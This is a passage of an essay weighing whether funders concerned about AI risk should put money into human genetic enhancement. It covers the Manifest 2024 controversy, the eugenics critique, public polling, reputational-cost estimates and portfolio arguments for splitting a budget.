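Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In June 2024 it took place in Berkeley, at a venue owned by Habryka's organisation. Soon afterwards *The Guardian* published an article linking the venue and its guests to racism and eugenics. One of the organisers responded in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, choosing people who were notable and had something interesting to share. The most controversial was the writer Richard Hanania. The organiser valued him for promoting prediction markets but found some of his tweets distasteful.

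The guest list shows how a funder could become associated with this. Anomaly was there because the organiser had enjoyed his talk on embryo screening. Other guests included Malcolm and Simone Collins, who were early investors in Bootstrap Bio, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith. No effective-altruist funder sponsored the festival, and the organiser guessed that only 15 to 25 percent of attendees considered themselves effective altruists, but the press still linked the festival to the movement.

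*Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest* accused the article of several factual errors, one serious enough for the newspaper to correct. An attendee wrote in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* that some of the article's details were unfair, but agreed that the event had given a platform to "a lot of problematic people". The controversy didn't change the guest list much. Thorstad notes that Hanania spoke again in 2025, and that Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, spoke in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

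Manifest is unlikely to have caused Good Ventures to withdraw from controversial causes, though people often say it did. Good Ventures published its decision on 14 June, less than a week after the festival and two days before the *Guardian* article, and had already told the affected grantees. Manifest may still have hardened Moskovitz's attitude. In the discussion that followed, he blamed rationalists, the community centred on LessWrong, for making room for extreme views through their habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea apart from its associations and the person who holds it. He wrote that he couldn't choose the movement's norms but could control "whether I fuel it".

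### Genomic liberty

Benson-Tilsen answers the charge of eugenics with a principle he calls genomic liberty, which holds that parents should be free to make genetic choices for their own children and that the state should neither make those choices nor push parents towards them. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he studies what eugenicists believed to work out how society could use the technology without repeating their abuses. He opposes paying some kinds of people to have children and others not to. He would like an international rule against governments forcing citizens to have children or to have particular personality traits, and he wouldn't want anyone to develop a genetic score for obedience. He avoids the word "enhancement" because it implies that some people are better than others.

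He also wants a "motivational firewall" between his reasons and his aims. He works on reprogenetics because he fears AI, and says so openly. But he offers the public a technology that should be good for parents and children even if AI poses no danger. Otherwise somebody could use the benefit to humanity to justify pressuring parents, as eugenicists did.

This is a serious answer, and it would rule out nearly everything that governments did in the name of eugenics. It is hardest to apply to a funder with an AI-risk budget, because she is paying only for the benefit to humanity. In the previous section's example, producing ten exceptional researchers was hundreds of times cheaper when starting from parents whose children would already have been well above average. She would therefore get the most for her money by choosing the parents, which the firewall forbids. If she respects the firewall,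 she has to accept the much higher price or hope that parents will pay it themselves.

Other defenders challenge the label "eugenics". *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, published partly in response to the Bostrom affair, begins with a German brother and sister whom the state forbade to marry. Most people support laws against incest partly because of the risk to the children. If that counts as eugenics, so does much of what clinics already do for couples who carry a serious genetic disease. This argument shows that calling a practice eugenics proves little against it, but someone can consistently support testing for Tay-Sachs disease, which kills most affected children before school age, and oppose selection for intelligence.

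A commenter on *New cause area* made the more practical suggestion of enhancing adults instead. Adults can choose for themselves, which removes the objection that parents are choosing for someone else, and enhancing them resembles things people already do to think better. The same commenter advised starting with disease and leaving personality and appearance until the public is ready. Benson-Tilsen preferred to discuss everything now, for the sake of honesty. He is surely right in the case of an AI-safety funder. If she paid for disease research while privately hoping to raise intelligence, and a journalist found out, she would confirm what critics such as Fyodor Urnov already believe about the whole industry.

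### What does the public think?

Benson-Tilsen says the subject is "probably not nearly as taboo as you think". He puts support at about 45 percent for preventing disease and 30 percent for increasing intelligence, but doesn't name a survey. Published polls give different figures depending on the question.

In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether changing a baby's genetic characteristics was an appropriate use of medical technology or took it too far. Seventy-two percent called it appropriate for treating a serious disease that the baby would have at birth, and 60 percent called it appropriate for reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life. Only 19 percent called it appropriate for making the baby more intelligent, and 80 percent said that went too far.

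People are more willing when asked what they would do themselves. In a survey published in *Science* in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans whether they would use various services to improve a child's chances of getting into a top college. If the service was free and safe, 38 percent were more likely than not to screen embryos and 28 percent to use gene editing.

These results partly support Benson-Tilsen. The subject isn't unmentionable if more than a quarter of Americans would consider it for their own children. But he seems too optimistic when he says that preventing disease is controversial and raising intelligence only somewhat more so, since Pew's poll found a 53-point gap between the two. A funder who pays for enhancement specifically to raise intelligence is choosing the purpose the public likes least.

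Polls of the general public don't quite measure what she needs to know, because her reputation matters most among the officials she wants to persuade, the researchers she wants to hire and the donors she wants to work with. A Senate aide with no personal objection to embryo screening may still avoid a group whose funder appears in an article about eugenics.

### How large would the damage have to be?

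Suppose a funder with a $300 million portfolio makes a $3 million enhancement grant, and the controversy makes the rest of the portfolio 1 percent less effective. That is a loss of $3 million, as much as the grant itself. If the grant money would otherwise have gone to the portfolio, the total cost is $6 million, and enhancement has to do twice as much good per dollar as the funder's other grants to break even.

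| Loss of effectiveness across the portfolio | Value lost | How much better than direct work enhancement has to be, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Just as good |
| 0.1% | $0.3 million | 1.1 times |
| 1% | $3 million | 2 times |
| 5% | $15 million | 6 times |

A small chance of a larger loss can cost as much. If she spends $300 million a year, a scandal that made the portfolio 10 percent less effective for two years would cost the equivalent of $60 million. If the grant has a 1 in 20 chance of causing that scandal, the expected cost is again $3 million.

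This calculation doesn't change the decision for most funders. If direct work is 18 times as cost-effective as enhancement, as estimated earlier, a $3 million enhancement grant does as much good as about $170,000 of direct work, and a funder should refuse it even if nobody would ever hear of it. Reputation changes the decision only for a funder who thinks enhancement is slightly more cost-effective than direct work. A funder as pessimistic about alignment research as Benson-Tilsen might think enhancement is ten times as cost-effective, and then she would make the grant despite even a 5 percent loss. She would also care less about damage to alignment research, since she thinks it achieves so little, though damage to work on a pause would still matter to her.

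Donors with smaller portfolios also have less to lose. If a donor's $10 million of other grants becomes 1 percent less effective, the loss is equivalent to only $100,000. Enhancement therefore suits small, independent donors better than large ones, which is consistent with who has funded it so far.

But a small donor can harm everyone else's work. Philanthropists gave about $120 million to AI safety in 2024, so a $3 million round that made all of that work 2.5 percent less effective would do as much damage as if the field had lost $3 million. Moskovitz thinks damage does spread this way. He says having a second large foundation in the field, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, didn't protect him when FTX collapsed, because outsiders assumed he shared the FTX founder's worldview.

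Giving the money through someone else wouldn't help much either. Moskovitz once suggested setting up an independent fund for controversial grants, and his staff told him it was naive to think critics would accept the distinction. In 2019, for example, he and Tuna funded unrelated work by a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still hold him responsible, and a public clarification helped only a little.

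### What evidence is there of a loss?

Nobody appears to have measured how an enhancement grant affects a funder's other work. The available evidence concerns similar controversies, and most of it is about individuals.

Two people commenting on *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* described how they were affected by the festival's inclusion of speakers with a record of offensive remarks about race. A Black attendee almost stayed away because of Hanania, then overheard him answering a question about why minorities "perform so poorly". The attendee felt fine overall but said many reasonable people wouldn't. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank doesn't attend because of such guests, though the festival would otherwise suit him. He is the sort of person an AI-safety funder wants to work with. Both were reacting to the speakers, though, and a grant to a stem-cell laboratory might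 not bother either of them.

If a $300 million portfolio loses $100,000 for each person who stays away for a year, 30 people would have to stay away for it to lose 1 percent. That many people may stay away, but two comments are not enough evidence that they do.

Funding decisions are somewhat better evidence. Habryka says that under Good Ventures' new policy his organisation can't get grants from Coefficient Giving, even though it works on AI safety. He describes the policy as a blacklist of methods and associations. Moskovitz didn't dispute that the cuts were broad, and said he had needed "broad strokes" because he couldn't examine every grantee. So a community did lose the support of the field's largest donor because it tolerated controversial ideas. But the loss fell on that community, and Good Ventures kept increasing its giving to its main causes.

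Moskovitz also believes the movement became less attractive to other funders as it expanded into more unusual causes. Habryka argues almost the reverse: that willingness to follow strange arguments attracted donors such as Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and that avoiding such arguments will drive away the cleverest and most ethical people. Each is describing the donors he knows. Tallinn's enhancement round fits Habryka's account, since it shows that at least one major AI-safety donor is willing to fund the idea. One forum reader observed that most hostile press coverage had been about FTX and about AI risk, which Good Ventures still funds, and that hardly any had been about the areas it left. This doesn't show that those areas were safe from bad press, because journalists may not have noticed them yet.

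The Bostrom affair is even harder to interpret. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped his Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, more than two years before his email became public, so the email may not explain why Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

A funder could try to measure the effect herself with a survey. She could describe the same AI-safety employer to two random groups of machine-learning students, tell one group that its main donor also funds enhancement, and ask both whether they would apply. If 20 percent of students would normally be interested, she would need about 900 in each group to reliably detect a fall to 15 percent, and about 25,000 in each to detect a fall to 19 percent. Losing 1 percent of the interested students would be enough to cancel out her grant, but that is a fall to only 19.8 percent, which is too small for any realistic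 survey to detect. She could use the survey to rule out a very large loss, but would have to rely on her own judgment about smaller ones.

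## What share of an AI-risk budget, if any, should go to enhancement?

A funder who ranks direct AI safety work above enhancement can still think enhancement deserves some of the world's money. Benson-Tilsen's warning that a correct consensus can produce a bad set of grants applies here too. Comparing causes takes time, so each funder picks one or two and concentrates on them. If they all correctly believe direct work matters more, they may all fund it and leave enhancement with almost nothing, even if each would agree that enhancement deserves a little. No list exists of who funds what, so nobody notices the gap.

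80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends a portfolio approach over "single-player" thinking, in which people choose as if nobody else will respond to their choice. Under the portfolio approach, members of a community list the good opportunities open to all of them, work out the ideal split of effort among these, and then each do whatever moves the actual split closest to it. A contributor to the discussion of *Effective altruism and free riding* would apply this to the whole world's effort and fund whatever falls furthest short of its ideal share.

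### A joint pool of $400 million

Suppose that funders have $400 million between them and agree to put 5 percent of the weight on enhancement and 95 percent on direct work. Under the logarithmic returns used earlier, the best split makes weight divided by spending equal in the two fields. With x as the millions spent on enhancement, that means

0.05 ÷ x = 0.95 ÷ (400 − x)

which gives x = 20. The pool should hold $20 million of enhancement, but this doesn't tell any one funder to spend 5 percent of her budget on it. If $40 million of the pool is hers, her best share depends on what the others have done with their $360 million.

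| Others give to enhancement | Others give to direct work | She should give to enhancement | Share of her budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $360 million | $20 million | 50% |
| $5 million | $355 million | $15 million | 38% |
| $20 million | $340 million | $0 | 0% |

If only $10 million of the pool were hers and nobody else funded enhancement, she should give it everything she has.

The 5 percent weight is invented, and the ideal amount of enhancement funding is proportional to it. The illustrative prices in earlier sections implied a weight of about 0.06 percent, at which the pool should include a little over $200,000 for enhancement. Jaan Tallinn's 2026 round alone was meant to distribute $2–4 million. A funder would have to set the weight at 1 percent before the ideal amount reached the top of that range, so one donor may already be providing all the enhancement funding that the portfolio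 argument justifies.

As a rough ideal, 80,000 Hours suggests that a community that agrees on its priorities put about 40 percent of its effort into the most effective problem area and spread 15 percent over neglected areas that might become top priorities later. If that 15 percent were split evenly among ten areas, including enhancement, enhancement would get 1.5 percent. These are shares of the community's whole effort, not of an AI-risk budget. 80,000 Hours also warns that its figures could easily change by ten percentage points or more.

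### Should a small donor split her money?

The standard advice to small donors is to pick one recipient. *Philanthropic diversification* credits a simple version of the argument to a 1997 article by Steven Landsburg, and *The one charity theorem* gives a short proof. If a gift is small compared with the fields it might go to, it hardly changes the value of the next dollar in any of them. The good it does is then roughly

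a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

where each x is the amount given to a field and each a is the good done by the next dollar there. With a fixed total to give, the donor does best by putting all of it where a is highest. Being unsure which a is highest makes no difference, since she can only act on her best guess.

People often defend a small enhancement grant as a hedge, by analogy with investing. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* rejects the analogy. It argues that if one lottery ticket wins 60 percent of the time and another wins 50 percent, you should buy the first. The article agrees that the world needs many approaches, but argues that a donor should count a charity's contribution to that variety as part of its value and then give everything to the best charity.

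The reason to split an AI-risk budget between direct safety work and enhancement is diminishing returns, not the wish to avoid backing the wrong cause. Suppose a budget would remove 0.6 percentage points of risk if spent on direct work and 0.5 if spent on enhancement. If half the money does half the good in each field, splitting it evenly removes 0.55 points, which is less than direct work alone. But if the first half of the money does 70 percent of the good in each field, splitting removes 0.42 + 0.35 = 0.77 points.

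This advice is compatible with the portfolio approach. If 400 donors with $1 million each gave in turn, each could check what earlier donors had funded and give everything to the field where the next dollar would do the most good. With a 5 percent weight on enhancement, about 20 donors would choose it, and the pool would reach its ideal split without any donor splitting a gift. The neglect Benson-Tilsen describes comes from donors who don't check what others have funded.

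Checking can also go wrong. Ten donors with $5 million each might spot the same gap at once and put $50 million into a field that should get $20 million, or they might all wait for the others to fill it. 80,000 Hours suggests that interested donors each cover part of the gap in proportion to their yearly giving. The funder with a tenth of the pool would then pay $2 million of the $20 million, or 5 percent of her budget. The share of her budget that she gives matches the ideal share for the whole pool only under an arrangement like this.

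The one-recipient rule also has an exception when a gift is large relative to the recipient's funding, as it could be for enhancement. A $1 million gift is less than 1 percent of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024, but it would add a third to a $3 million enhancement round and, under logarithmic returns, cut the value of the next dollar by a quarter. A donor who ranks enhancement first may therefore need to stop funding it partway through her budget, but the exception gives no reason to fund enhancement to a donor who ranks it well below direct work. *Give to multiple charities?* adds that splitting a budget loses little value when two options are nearly equal, but here the prices differ 18-fold.

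### Torn between short and long timelines

Large funders have a further reason to spread their money. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put significant resources behind several "worldviews", meaning sets of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, morals or method, that each favour one kind of giving. For example, the organisation's estimates implied that if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, campaigns for caged hens did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. If hens don't matter, the campaigns did no good.

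Karnofsky's case requires that the funder find several worldviews highly plausible and that returns diminish steeply within each. He guessed that, at Open Philanthropy's scale, ten times as much money in a cause would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews and, at equal funding, one does five times as much good as each of the others. Equal funding then yields 5 units from the favourite and 1 from each of the other nine, or 14 in all. Putting everything into the favourite gives it ten times the money but only doubles its yield, for a total of 10. If his guess held at every scale, the best split would give the favourite a little over half the money.

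He also imagines people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. Each might promise to put some money into the others' causes if she turns out to be the rich one, because keeping the promise would reduce what she achieves by at most half and would help the others enormously. A funder with short timelines and one with long timelines could make the same bargain.

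It is less clear that one funder should treat her own doubts about timelines this way. In *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, Coefficient Giving is most persuaded by the moral argument that worldviews may disagree about what kind of thing matters, which leaves no common scale for comparing them. Short and long timelines can be compared on a common scale, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so a funder can weight the fast and slow worlds by their probabilities, as in the earlier calculations, and fund whatever comes out best.

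Still, she may distrust her hazard rates too much to rely on them alone, and Karnofsky counts that kind of doubt as a reason to diversify. Suppose she gives the slow world a 20 percent chance and sets aside $20 million of a $100 million budget for work that pays off if AGI is decades away. Enhancement would have to compete for that money with long-term theoretical research, training for young researchers and saving. If a quarter went to enhancement, that would be $5 million, or 5 percent of her budget. That is probably too much, because a good deal of direct work is useful in both worlds and she should subtract what other donors already give.

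The policy was written for very large funders. Karnofsky says it doesn't make sense for someone giving even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better. A funder deciding where to put $1 million is closer to that donor than to Open Philanthropy.

### Ways of paying

One option is to give enhancement its own budget, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to do in its theme rounds. The fund created these rounds partly for work that might not have won support in its earlier rounds. They were needed because AI had come to take most of the fund's money, which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports was once spread more widely, including on nuclear war. A fixed budget with its own expert recommenders answers the objection that AI specialists can't judge biology, and it limits how much enhancement can take from AI safety. But the limit may be too high or too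 low. The fund planned the same amount each for enhancement, climate change and animal welfare, which suggests that nobody set the amounts by estimating what an additional dollar would achieve.

A fixed budget also changes what outside donors achieve. If a donor pays for an enhancement project that Tallinn would have funded from a general budget, most of Tallinn's freed money would probably go to AI safety. If he would have funded it from the theme budget, the freed money goes to the next enhancement project on the list.

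The fund's usual allocation software also protects minority views, because it alternates between recommenders (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). If only one of six recommenders ranks enhancement first, it can still get funded, though it would get nothing under a majority vote.

A stake in an enhancement company may return money that the funder can spend on direct work, which partly answers the objection about cost. Suppose she invests $3 million with a 10 percent chance of getting $15 million back in ten years. The expected return is $1.5 million, but she can use it against AI risk only if AGI hasn't arrived. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the expected amount she can use is about $900,000. At 20 percent, it is about $160,000. Investment helps least when timelines are short, which is also when enhancement is least worth funding. It wouldn't protect her reputation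 either, since critics would say she was profiting from embryo selection. It also can't fund research that has no customers.

A funder can make small grants with stopping points, such as paying for a roadmap first and deciding later whether to fund the laboratory. The costs and probabilities below are invented.

| Stage | Cost if it goes ahead | Chance of getting this far | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
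| Outside experts review the roadmap | $0.1 million | 100% | $0.1 million |
| A study of whether genetic effects keep adding up | $1 million | 50% | $0.5 million |
| A laboratory programme | $10 million | 25% | $2.5 million |

She expects to spend $3.1 million instead of $11.1 million. If the early stages stop only projects that would have failed anyway, she loses none of the benefit. Direct work's advantage would then narrow from 18 times, the figure for the single $10 million grant priced earlier, to between five and six times. Real reviewers would also reject some good projects, and each stage takes time.

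Funding the research in stages is the best answer to the objection that nobody knows whether the science will work, but it doesn't answer the objection about timelines. A funder who is sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years would learn nothing useful from a favourable report on embryo methods, and should commission a roadmap for adult enhancement or none at all. Benson-Tilsen doubts that adult methods will be quick, but says he is enthusiastic about such roadmaps.

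**An AI-risk funder could leave enhancement to other donors.** Donors with no AI-safety work to protect risk less damage to their reputations by funding it, and they can do so for the sake of healthier children, whatever happens with AI. This fits 80,000 Hours' advice that members of a community should each do what they are best placed to do relative to the others.

It doesn't help if the critics are right that the technology itself will do harm. 80,000 Hours warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone. Suppose 20 donors independently judge a project that would do 1 unit of harm, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each has only a 16 percent chance of thinking the project beneficial, but there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. For risky projects, 80,000 Hours suggests following the median view. The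 median AI-safety funder gives enhancement nothing, though that is weak evidence of harm if most funders have never studied it. An independent donor should at least ask the critics for their objections before funding it.

### What each position would do with $100 million

A funder who expects AGI soon, or who accepts the price comparison, would give enhancement **nothing** and spend the whole $100 million on direct work. One commenter on *New cause area* reached the same answer without relying on timelines, arguing that the research is expensive and slow, that it wasn't clear which grants would be tractable, and that treating severe genetic disease would do more obvious good. A funder can take this position without opposing other people's grants, but some critics go further and want leaders of the effective altruism movement to condemn the idea.

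A small hedge might be $1–5 million of the $100 million, released in stages. The commenter who called enhancement a "secondary strategy" thought a small share would be easier to defend in public than making it a top cause. Diminishing returns could justify this hedge if the funder gives enhancement a weight of a few percent. At the much lower weight implied by the earlier prices, only something like the $100,000 review is defensible, and only if a good result could change her mind.

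**A main priority.** Benson-Tilsen prefers funding a ban or enhancement to funding alignment research. This is a claim about where the next dollar should go, so enhancement's total share could still be small. In the $400 million example, enhancement is the best use of the first dollar even though it should end up with only 5 percent. In the comments on *New cause area*, he agreed that it "wouldn't make sense" for enhancement to become a top priority immediately, and said he was asking for more people to investigate whether it deserves substantially more money. A funder who shares his view would take money from technical alignment research and fund every promising enhancement project she could find. But few teams are ready to use the money, so most of next year's $100 million would still go to campaigning for a ban.
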